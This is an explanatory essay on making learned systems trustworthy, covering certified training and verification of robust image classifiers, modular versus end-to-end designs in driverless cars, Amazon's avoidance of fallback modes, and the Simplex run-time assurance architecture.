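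Such errors can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose one layer turns x and y into x + y and x − y, and the next layer does the same to the results, giving 2x and 2y. If x and y can each vary by ε either way, the true radius of each output is 2ε, but IBP computes 4ε. After twenty such layers, with constants large enough to keep every neuron on, IBP's range would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times too wide.

### Putting the bound in the loss

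In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that the method's bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but showed that a network can adapt during training until the bounds become tight.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. With two labels and a margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the example with ε = 0.1, the margin is 1.2 for the original input, 0.9 for the worst allowed input and 0.1 by the IBP bound, so the losses are 0.26, 0.34 and 0.64. Ordinary training reduces the loss on the original input. Adversarial training reduces the loss on a bad input found by search, which tends to underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training reduces the loss calculated from the IBP bound, which is never lower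 than the worst-case loss.

The formula r′ = |W|r shows that training can narrow the ranges by shrinking the weights, or by switching a neuron off for all the allowed inputs, which makes its radius zero. A neuron that is always off is also stable, which saves the verifier work. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, found that fewer neurons are active in certified networks. But these changes remove information. For example, a neuron may detect an edge by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. Halving its weights halves both its radius and the signal from the edge.

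Training on the IBP bound alone from the start tends to be unstable. Gowal and colleagues raised ε gradually and moved from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss over many passes through the data. More recent methods mix the IBP loss with an adversarial one:

loss = α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (adversarial loss)

This formula defines the method MTL-IBP. Another method, SABR, applies IBP to a smaller box around an input that an attack has found. Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial loss with a measure of how far the network's outputs on attacked images differ from those of an adversarially trained "teacher" on the originals. A mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove that the network is robust, and a verifier still has to check each image after training.

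### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The table below gives accuracy in per cent. The figure for ordinary networks is the median of the ten best in *VanillaBench* (2026). Melis and colleagues reported the results for adversarial training, AD-CERT and SortNet, a special architecture that another team designed. The SABR results come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), and the MTL-IBP results come from Ladner and colleagues.

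| Network | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary networks | 99.44 | – | 99.44 | – |
| CNN7, adversarial training | 88.67 | About 0 | 73.55 | About 0 |
| CNN7, AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| CNN7, SABR | 81.96 | 64.11 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| CNN7, MTL-IBP | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

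Compared with the best ordinary networks, the MTL-IBP networks lose 16 percentage points of standard accuracy at 2/255 and 42 points at 8/255. This comparison overstates the loss at equal compute, because the ordinary networks may have different architectures. The adversarially trained CNN7 reaches 88.67%, so certified training lowers the standard accuracy a CNN7 can reach by at least 5 points at 2/255 and 31 points at 8/255.

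These figures may still overstate how well certified training works. Kaulen and colleagues chose training settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that they call "clearly problematic". When they used separate images to choose the settings at 2/255, every method did worse.

For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, the gap between standard and certified accuracy consists mostly of real failures. The network labelled 5,719 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier proved 3,549 of those robust. The verifier ran out of time on only 134 images, so it found an allowed change that altered the label for at least 2,036 of the correctly labelled images. At 2/255, it timed out on 658 images. A wider version of the 2/255 network had higher standard accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%), and the verifier timed out on 1,433 images. If all of those images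 were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.61%.

### What current verifiers can handle

In the research workshop report *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (April 2020) complained that researchers were still testing verifiers on ACAS Xu, whose networks have orders of magnitude fewer neurons than realistic ones, and recommended regular competitions. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began the same year and has run annually since.

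Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026. Each earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It uses a graphics processor to compute tighter bounds than IBP does. If those bounds are not enough, it splits the problem into cases as Reluplex does. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

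The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for the largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, although some of those problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties, with pixel changes of up to 1/255, for two small vision transformers that have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters but a more complicated architecture. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers of this test had removed most images with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose false proofs.

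Certified networks can also be hard to verify. One set of 60 problems came from six such networks, and 36 of them had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds in earlier runs. The winner solved 38 of the 60. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours of verification to compare a selection of MTL-IBP networks at 2/255. When they cut the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, verification took 208 hours and the same networks still ranked highest. They argue that researchers should design training methods that make networks quick to verify, instead of repeatedly raising time limits to prove robustness on a few more images.

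Devanbu and colleagues also called for research into which architectures are easier to verify, so that developers could choose them. Engineers of high-confidence software already restrict the structure of their programs to make verification easier. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are restricted in a similar way. Their designers used fewer layers and attention heads and replaced one type of layer with another, and the resulting networks have standard accuracies of only about 60%.

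SortNet has a 1-Lipschitz architecture, which means that its outputs can never change by more than its inputs do. If no input moves by more than ε, no score moves by more than ε either, so the correct label keeps the highest score whenever it leads by more than 2ε. A single run of the network is enough to check this.

### Is the loss inherent?

Researchers disagree about how much of the lost accuracy is unavoidable in a robust classifier and how much is due to loose bounds and poor training. People would give the same label to a photograph and to a copy whose pixel values differ by at most 8 out of 255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should be possible in principle. Researchers do not yet know whether a network of practical size can learn to be one from the available data.

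Training for robustness lowers accuracy somewhat even when the robustness does not have to be proved. *VanillaBench* reports that networks trained only to withstand attacks at 8/255, without proofs, typically have a standard accuracy about 11 points below the best ordinary networks and about 8 points below ordinary networks of the same architecture. Loose bounds cannot explain this loss, because adversarial training does not use bounds.

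Certified accuracy at 8/255 also shows signs of reaching a ceiling. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the original IBP method with an automated search and obtained 35.35%. The best result for a ReLU network in the table is 35.84%, and they treat differences of up to half a point as noise, so by this measure there has been almost no progress since 2018.

A CNN7 adversarially trained at 8/255 had a standard accuracy of 73.55%, compared with 54% to 57% after certified training. It also withstood attacks on 42% of the images, compared with 37% for AD-CERT. The adversarially trained network thus appears to be both more accurate and more robust than the certified versions, and making robustness provable appears to lower standard accuracy by another 16 to 20 points. The robustness comparison is less certain because a stronger attack might succeed on more images.

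Poor tuning caused part of the accuracy loss that earlier papers reported. Kaulen and colleagues raised the standard accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, from 46.29% to 55.11% at a perturbation size of 8/255, and its certified accuracy also rose slightly. *CTBENCH* had already found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappears when researchers tune the older ones equally well.

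SortNet is the best evidence that the ceiling comes from the method rather than the task. At a distance of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher than that of the best ReLU network in the table, with similar standard accuracy. But at 2/255 it does much worse than the others on both measures, so no single architecture is best at both distances.

Training with tighter bounds gives worse results than IBP, which suggests that loose bounds are not the whole problem. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the worse results to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make the training loss harder to reduce. At 8/255, the evidence suggests that robustness itself lowers accuracy substantially with current methods, and that the way researchers make networks provable roughly doubles the drop. Nobody has shown that either part of the drop is unavoidable.

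### What the proofs leave out

Users want a classifier that gives the right label under real conditions, and robustness at a distance ε is a much narrower property. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is robust at any distance, and on CIFAR-10 it would have a certified accuracy of 10%. Certified accuracy is also measured only on the test images. For a new image, a verifier can show that small changes would not alter the classifier's label, but not that the label is right.

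The allowed changes also differ from most changes a camera encounters. Brightening a whole image by 9/255 takes it outside the range of a proof at 8/255, and so does shifting it sideways by one pixel if it contains a sharp edge. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of change.

Researchers can state some of these other changes mathematically. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers camera movement in indoor scenes, and the best verifiers solved 99 of its 100 problems. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and several verifiers solved all 72 problems. Those proofs cover only the images that network can generate, so their value depends on how closely the images resemble real slanted handwriting.

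## Driverless cars: one end-to-end network or inspectable parts

Robustness to small pixel changes can be written as a one-line condition, but nobody has written one for good driving, so developers of driverless cars need other ways to check their systems. One is to design the software so that people can read what it has perceived and what it plans to do. Waymo, the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States, trains its driving network as a whole but also has it produce readable outputs, and a separate layer checks every plan. In published comparisons, producing readable outputs reduced driving performance slightly or not at all, but most of these tests did not account for how other traffic would react to the car.

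### Separate modules

The traditional design divides driving into steps. A perception module finds objects and lanes in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers the car along it. Each module passes its results to the next in a fixed format, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds.

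Because each module has its own job, engineers can test it alone. They can run the perception module on labelled photographs and count the pedestrians it misses. They can also give the planning module a made-up list of objects, including a child stepping out from behind a van, without staging the scene.

When a car fails to slow for a cyclist, the recorded outputs help engineers find the fault. If the cyclist is missing from the list of objects, the fault is in perception. If she is on the list, the engineers can correct her predicted path by hand and run the planner again to see whether the car now slows. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, counts this ability to trace faults among the main advantages of modules, along with being able to replace one algorithm without extensive changes to the others.

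The fixed format also discards information. Kapse gives the example of an object detector that passes on only a box and a label. The planner then receives a box labelled "cyclist", but no indication that the cyclist is looking over her shoulder. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module to a detection score that has little to do with planning.

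Errors also build up along the chain of modules. For example, a misread traffic light can lead to a wrong path and then to a collision. If each of three modules handles 99% of situations correctly, and their errors are independent, then only about 97% of plans will be right when any single error spoils the plan.

### The case for a single network

An end-to-end model learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions with no prescribed steps in between. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 system that used 29 hidden neurons to compute a steering direction from a 30 × 32 pixel camera image and a smaller laser image.

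Tesla is the best-known advocate of the end-to-end design today. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, published the company's reasons in October 2025, and *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, reproduces part of his text. Elluswamy accepts that modular systems may be easier to develop and debug at first. But he argues that the interfaces between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined, and that human values are easier to learn from data than to codify. For example, a programmer would struggle to write a rule for how far a car may cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

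Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that Tesla previously used modules "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla thus gave up some testability in the hope of better driving. The same article reports that Wayve, a startup that trains one large network for the whole driving task, expects its network to adapt more easily to new cities. Both companies believe that simple architectures will perform better than complex ones as data and computing power grow.

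Some independent researchers also object to prescribed intermediate outputs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GGDriver* that the labels needed to train a model to produce these outputs are expensive and tie the model to one dataset's sensors and categories. Such labels also train the network to represent what an annotator chose to mark, which may not be what the planner needs.

With a single network, engineers lose the record of what the car perceived, and the numbers inside the network are no substitute for it.

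However, many systems that their developers call end-to-end have recognisable parts. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out that the term describes how a network learns, not how its designers divide it up. UniAD, an influential research system from 2023, has separate parts for detecting and tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movements and planning, but all of them are trained to improve the final plan. Engineers can inspect these parts, though Guan and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which one caused a failure. Training the parts together also makes them depend on one another.

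### Waymo's mixture

Waymo once had many small modules, such as ones to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving, a view Tesla shares.

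Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes the replacement, which has three large components:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for fast reactions.
- The driving VLM, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should take another route.
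- The world decoder uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car.

The encoders pass the decoder embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. Embeddings can therefore carry details that no engineer thought to include in a format. Training uses the error in the final output to correct all three components, so if information about where a pedestrian is looking would improve the decoder's output, an encoder can learn to supply it.

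The model also outputs explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. Waymo says it uses these to check plans while the car is driving, run simulations efficiently, and give clear feedback in evaluation and training. Understanding AI explains that engineers who know what was in a scene can also check whether the sensor fusion encoder found all of it. Waymo therefore keeps one of the unit tests of the modular design without requiring everything the planner uses to be in a readable format.

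Finally, a separate onboard layer checks every path the network proposes. In the August 2026 post, Waymo describes this layer as an AI-based system that compares the path with physical constraints and traffic laws. If the path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer is meant to stop the car from following it.

Waymo presents this design as a reply to its rivals. Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, that the company had found that pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo had built an end-to-end research model, EMMA, and reported that it had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computation. Dolgov told Understanding AI that an end-to-end design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head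 start, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate.

The designs may also be more alike than the companies suggest. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", and expects Wayve to need more components that are easy to test as it brings its technology to market.

### What readable outputs cost

Researchers often compare driving networks on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In the first version, a network plans the next four seconds of driving, and the plan gets a single score out of 100 based on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. The second version adds measures such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane.

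The best controlled comparison is in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* by Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026). They trained a planner called TransFuser with and without perception labels. With the labels, the network also learns to draw a map of the scene from above and to detect other road users. They then repeated the comparison with a "guide", a large pretrained image network whose internal representations the planner learns to imitate. The last two rows of the table compare UniAD with GGDriver, the planner that Sun and colleagues built without perception labels.

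| Planner | Benchmark | With perception labels | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, no guide | NAVSIM v2 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| TransFuser, best of five guides | NAVSIM v2 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| TransFuser, worst of five guides | NAVSIM v2 | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| DiffusionDrive, best result with a guide | NAVSIM v2 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| UniAD (with), GGDriver (without) | NAVSIM v1 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| UniAD (with), GGDriver (without) | Bench2Drive | 45.81 | 72.18 |

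The labels raised TransFuser's score in all three comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. DiffusionDrive scored 0.4 points higher without them. The labels seem to help most when the network has no other good source of visual knowledge, and they make almost no difference when it has one. The large gaps between UniAD and GGDriver are weak evidence about the labels, because the two systems are three years apart and differ in many other ways.

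These results concern readable outputs that the network produces alongside its internal representations, as Waymo's does. A planner that receives only a list of objects may lose more. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, gives some idea of how much. Researchers give it the true positions of everything in the scene, as a perfect perception module would. It scored 89.1 on NAVSIM v1, compared with 94.2 for GGDriver and 94.8 for human drivers. But on a harder set of scenes in NAVSIM v2, it scored 56.6, while the best camera-based planner that Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested scored 49.2. A real perception module would make mistakes and lower PDM-Closed's scores, but an explicit list of objects evidently contains enough information to compete with current networks in difficult scenes.

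Readable outputs can also add computing time. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) found that detection, tracking, mapping and the two prediction tasks took up 71.8% of UniAD's running time. A network without these tasks produced a plan in 138 milliseconds, compared with 465 for UniAD. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.9 metres in the shorter time and 6.5 metres in the longer one.

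One way to avoid this drawback is to use perception modules only during training. In *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026) used one module to train planners to ignore background such as sky and buildings, and another to train them to recognize which scenes call for similar driving. The first improved all six planners they tried, and the second raised the score of a planner called DrivoR from 46.3 to 47.7 on the harder NAVSIM scenes. They removed both modules after training, so the finished planners drive better but produce no additional output for testers to inspect.

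A readable output is also weak evidence about a plan if the planner makes little use of it. *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of several intermediate modules in an earlier system hardly lowered its planning performance. The perception part of such a system could pass every test even if the planner did not use its output. Waymo's validation layer partly avoids this problem because it checks the path itself. If the list of objects is correct, the layer can detect a path that would hit one of them, regardless of what information the planner used.

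Some restrictions improve driving and make a network easier to inspect. GGDriver generates 64 candidate paths and projects each one onto the camera images. For each path, it then processes in detail only the image blocks that the path crosses, about 8 out of 64. This version scored 94.2 on NAVSIM v1, compared with 90.15 for a version in which every candidate used all the blocks. An engineer can see which blocks the network used for each path. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the network gets only coarse information about anything important that lies off every path.

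### Replayed drives and closed-loop simulation

The simplest way to test a planner on recorded drives is to measure how far its path is from the human driver's. Guan and colleagues explain that this kind of test, called open-loop, often fails to measure collisions, rule-breaking or recovery from the planner's own mistakes. A path half a metre from the human's may be just as safe, or it may clip a parked car. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) examined the weakness of such tests with a planner that used only data on the car's own motion, without camera or lidar data. *MAP* cites earlier work in which motion data alone gave competitive results.

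A better test replays the recorded traffic while the software drives its own path, but Waymo considers this insufficient as well because the other vehicles do not respond to the car. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 20 metres per second, with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared for an object in the road. In the replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the braking car after 3.9 seconds. A real driver who braked equally hard one second later would stop 10 metres behind it.

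Replay can also hide faults. If another driver in the recording slowed down to let the human driver merge, that car will slow down at the same moment in the replay, even if the software merges dangerously. Replay can miss gradual drift too. A planner that strays slightly from its lane receives views that were rare in its training data, which may make its next decision worse. A tester who returns the car to the recorded position before every decision will never see these errors build up.

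In closed-loop simulation, the software's decision changes the car's position, the other road users respond, and the simulator generates new sensor data for the next decision. Waymo's simulator can produce synthetic camera and lidar data from a compact description of the objects and the road. Testers can also change the weather or the time of day with a text prompt. This gives them far more control than recorded drives, which contain only the situations the cars happened to encounter.

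The choice of test can change which planner looks better. On the standard NAVSIM v2 scenes, the original TransFuser scored 83.6, and Rap*, a planner that Zhang, Tian and colleagues trained with a guide but no perception labels, scored 83.7. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator in which surrounding vehicles react, TransFuser scored 22.1 and Rap* scored 10.3. NAVSIM's standard scenes don't include such reactions, so the small differences in the table may not carry over to real traffic. On Bench2Drive, which is also closed-loop, GGDriver successfully completed only 45% of 220 short routes, although its NAVSIM v1 score was almost as high as a human's.

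A closed-loop test is only as good as its simulated traffic. If the simulated drivers give way too readily, dangerous merging will look safe. Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and its "Critic", a system that looks for bad driving, from the same foundation model. Waymo says that without a good Critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But if the shared model represents a situation wrongly, the driver could make a mistake in it, the simulator could leave it out and the Critic could miss the mistake, much as independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Human reviewers and rider reports give Waymo some protection because they do not depend on the model.

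### Testing the validation layer

Checking a path is easier than generating one. Some checks, such as whether the path requires harder braking than the tyres allow, may be simple enough to test like ordinary software. But Waymo describes the layer that checks paths as AI-based, so unlike a simple, formally verified backup controller, it can also make mistakes that nobody programmed.

Waymo calls the layer that checks driving plans independent, but its December 2025 post describes using the model's explicit objects and signals from the world decoder for those checks. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the planner may choose a path that would hit them, and the layer may approve it.

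Suppose, for example, that the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and that the layer misses 1% of such paths. If the misses are independent of what caused the danger, a dangerous path gets through once in a million hours. Now suppose that a fifth of the dangerous paths arise because the encoder overlooked something, and that the layer misses all of these and still misses 1% of the rest. It then misses 20.8% of dangerous paths, and one gets through about every 48,000 hours. Testing the layer only on scenes where the list of objects is correct would not reveal the difference.

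A separate layer makes testing faster. By the rule of three, testers who want to show with 95% confidence that the layer misses fewer than 1% of dangerous paths must try it on about 300 such paths without a miss. If the planner proposes one dangerous path per 10,000 hours, collecting 300 on the road would take 3 million hours of driving. In simulation, testers can create them directly. But the created paths must resemble those the planner proposes, which may change whenever Waymo retrains the planner.

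Testers must also count false alarms, because rejecting a good path on a motorway could cause a crash. Neither of Waymo's posts gives a rate for false alarms or missed dangers.

### Fleet safety records

In December 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. By August 2026, they had driven more than 200 million miles. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* puts Tesla's total without human supervision at 380,000 miles. Even if Tesla had no serious crashes in those miles, the rule of three would exclude only rates above about one serious crash per 127,000 miles.

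More miles alone would not show which architecture is safer. Waymo uses lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, and the two companies operate their fleets differently. Thirumalai himself told Fortune (2025) that nobody could compare Waymo's system statistically with another, because the companies lack comparable safety metrics. Waymo also retrains its software continually, so its mileage total covers many versions. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* lists twelve criteria that the company applies before any major change, because no single metric or method can establish safety.

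To isolate the effect of the architecture, a company would have to keep the sensors, maps and training data the same and remove only the readable outputs and the validation layer. Thirumalai's statement that pure end-to-end systems fell short suggests that Waymo has made some such comparison, but he gave Axios no figures. The effect of the validation layer alone would be easier to measure, because Waymo could record every path the layer rejects and simulate what would have happened if the car had followed it.

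## Backup modes: Amazon's rule against them and the aircraft that rely on them

When Waymo's validation layer rejects a path, the car needs something else to do. A fallback is a different mechanism that takes over when the main one fails, and engineers disagree about whether to rely on one. Amazon's engineers avoid fallbacks almost entirely because code that runs only in emergencies is hard to test and often fails when needed. Some aircraft do use them, with a complex controller for normal flight and a simple one that takes over when danger is near. Both approaches make a system easier to trust, but Amazon's systems do extra work every day, and the aircraft cannot use their full performance.

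### Code that runs only in emergencies

Jacob Gabrielson, an Amazon engineer, argued against fallbacks in *Modes Considered Harmful* (2006), originally a post on an internal company blog. He treats the number of operating modes as one of the most important measures of a system's complexity. In his main example, a service has to send a message to another service that may be down. Programmers usually propose trying to send the message and, if that fails, writing it to disk and retrying later.

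The disk-writing code may then go unused for months. Meanwhile the disk may fill up, a configuration file may disappear, or a change elsewhere in the program may break the code. Gabrielson calls this code rot. During an emergency, the saved messages may also fill the disk and lead engineers to investigate the wrong machine. He also sees a fallacy in the design, because the programmers avoid writing to disk in normal service as too slow, but it will be just as slow in an emergency.

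*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, a later article from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a fallback that caused a major outage in about 2001. Amazon's shopping website had started to show up-to-date shipping speeds for every product. Some pages listed 25 or more products, and the database that held the speeds could not keep up. The team gave each web server a cache, a separate program that stores answers for reuse. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly.

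This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up. The servers were all waiting for it, so no pages loaded. Amazon's warehouses depended on the same database and stopped working worldwide. Without the fallback, the website would only have stopped showing shipping speeds.

A simple test, such as disabling one cache, would not have revealed the danger. Suppose there were 100 web servers, each with its own cache, and the caches answered 95% of requests. One failed cache would have increased the load on the database by 19%, which it might have handled easily. If all 100 had failed, the load would have risen twentyfold.

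### Making the emergency path the everyday path

Gabrielson's remedy is for the messaging service to write every message to disk before sending it. This is slower on average, but the disk-writing code runs all the time, so engineers soon notice if it breaks.

AWS applies the same idea to services with two sources of data. The service queries both continuously and might choose at random which answer to use. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 uses without a failure. That would take 300 years if engineers used the backup once a year, but 30 seconds if a service handled 1,000 requests a second and used the backup's answer for one in a hundred. But those uses cover only ordinary conditions. To learn whether the database could survive the loss of every cache, Amazon would have had to send it the full load, and a database that could handle the full load would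 not have needed caches.

Another option is to deliver data before anyone needs it. AWS sends login credentials to its customers' rented servers in advance, and the credentials remain valid for many hours. If the delivery system breaks, the servers can keep using the credentials they have.

The rule has exceptions. AWS tells engineers who need a fallback to run it as often as possible in production. Its advice to customers is also more permissive. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* suggests queuing customers' changes so that a service can still accept them while its main database is unavailable.

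A system can also do **constant work**, meaning the same amount of work whatever happens. MacCárthaigh (2023), in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*, describes how AWS does this in Route 53, a service that directs internet traffic to customers' servers. Machines called health checkers test those servers every few seconds and report which ones are working. A health checker that could support 10,000 checks always sends 10,000 results, even if customers have set up only ten checks and the other 9,990 results are dummies.

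Route 53 then sends a fixed-size table to the machines that answer traffic requests. For each request, these machines look up every possible destination in the table, even if the first one is healthy. A large power cut therefore changes the entries in the table but adds no work. A more obvious design, which would update the traffic records whenever a server failed, could require millions of updates at once during such a power cut. The system also repairs itself, because a machine that misses one table gets a complete new one a few seconds later.

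MacCárthaigh considers the energy used for the dummy results negligible. The waste is larger for a website that needs 100 web servers at its busiest and half as many at other times. If the busy period lasts 12 hours a day, running all 100 constantly takes 2,400 server-hours a day instead of 1,800, or a third more. MacCárthaigh recommends adding and removing servers in this case. That is a change of mode, but it happens daily, so faults in it show up quickly.

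Candea and Fox's *Crash-Only Software* (2003) applies the same reasoning to shutdown and startup. Most programs have an orderly shutdown for normal use and a recovery procedure for crashes. A crash-only program has no orderly shutdown, so the only way to stop it is to crash it from outside, for example by cutting the power. It runs its recovery code every time it starts.

Candea and Fox found that crashing could even save time. Windows XP took 61 seconds for an orderly restart and 48 seconds to restart after a crash, and the Linux system they tried took 104 and 75 seconds. Neither system lost important data. Programs keep an orderly shutdown mainly because it lets them run faster in normal use. For example, many file systems hold recent changes in memory to avoid slow writes to disk, and may need lengthy repairs if a crash interrupts them.

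To make crashes harmless, programmers must keep all important data in separate stores that can survive a crash. Each part of the system must also stop waiting after a set time, and most requests must be safe to repeat. Candea and Fox expected these requirements to reduce the amount of work a system can do in a given time. Their prototype could restart individual components in less than a second, and it completed 78% more requests than an ordinary version when faults occurred. That figure doesn't account for any reduction in work completed when there are no faults.

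### The Simplex architecture

Restarting helps when a component has stopped or got into a bad state. Candea and Fox do not try to handle components that keep running but give wrong answers, which is the main danger with a learned controller. If a neural network responds to a certain situation with a dangerous command, it will give the same command in that situation after a restart.

The Simplex architecture deals with this kind of failure by adding a second controller. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, explains that it combines two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

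Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a sorting program. In the example, programmers can formally verify bubble sort, a slow method, but not a faster, more complicated one. The system runs the fast program first, and a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. The system then checks that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses bubble sort instead, so the final answer is always correct, whatever the fast program does.

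Gabrielson's objection still applies if the answer is needed quickly. Bubble sort needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items, while a fast method needs about 20 million. At a billion comparisons per second, the backup would take more than eight minutes and the main program about a fiftieth of a second.

A flight computer cannot check a steering command in this way, because nobody can say exactly which command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept a command if the simple controller could still recover from the state it leads to, and reject it otherwise.

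Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control rules based on those of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha argues that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle. Purdue University's *Using simplicity to control complexity*, a set of slides on the 2001 article, explains that engineers design the simple controller to make this range as large as possible, accepting lower performance in return.

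Engineers have since turned to this approach for learned systems, which they cannot check against a full specification. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) proposes placing a learned component inside a protective architecture for this reason. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as the layer that protects such systems during operation.

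### The switching rule

"Run time assurance" is the general name for systems that monitor a controller and override its unsafe commands, and Simplex is one kind. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the rule for switching controllers using the example of a car heading straight for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The monitor therefore has to check whether the car can still stop, not just whether it has hit anything.

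Suppose that the brakes can slow the car by a = 5 metres per second squared. At a speed of v, the car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it is in a recoverable state if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), it needs 400/10 = 40 metres. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It predicts the car's position and speed 0.1 seconds later if the car follows the complex controller's command.
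2. It checks whether the car could still stop from there.
3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it applies the brakes.

Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and the complex controller commands a steady speed of 20 metres per second. The car travels 2 metres between checks and needs 40 metres to stop. The monitor allows the command at 50, 48, 46, 44 and 42 metres, because the car will still have at least 40 metres left at the next check. At 40 metres, following the command would leave only 38, so the monitor brakes and the car stops just as it reaches the wall.

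Every command the monitor accepts leads to a recoverable state, and braking from a recoverable state always stops the car in time. If the car starts in a recoverable state, it can therefore never hit the wall. This proof of safety holds whether the complex controller is a neural network, a person or a random number generator. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof, although retraining weakens any earlier test results for the network itself.

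An aircraft's recoverable states are much harder to describe in a formula. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends safely. The simulation requires a good model of the aircraft and becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

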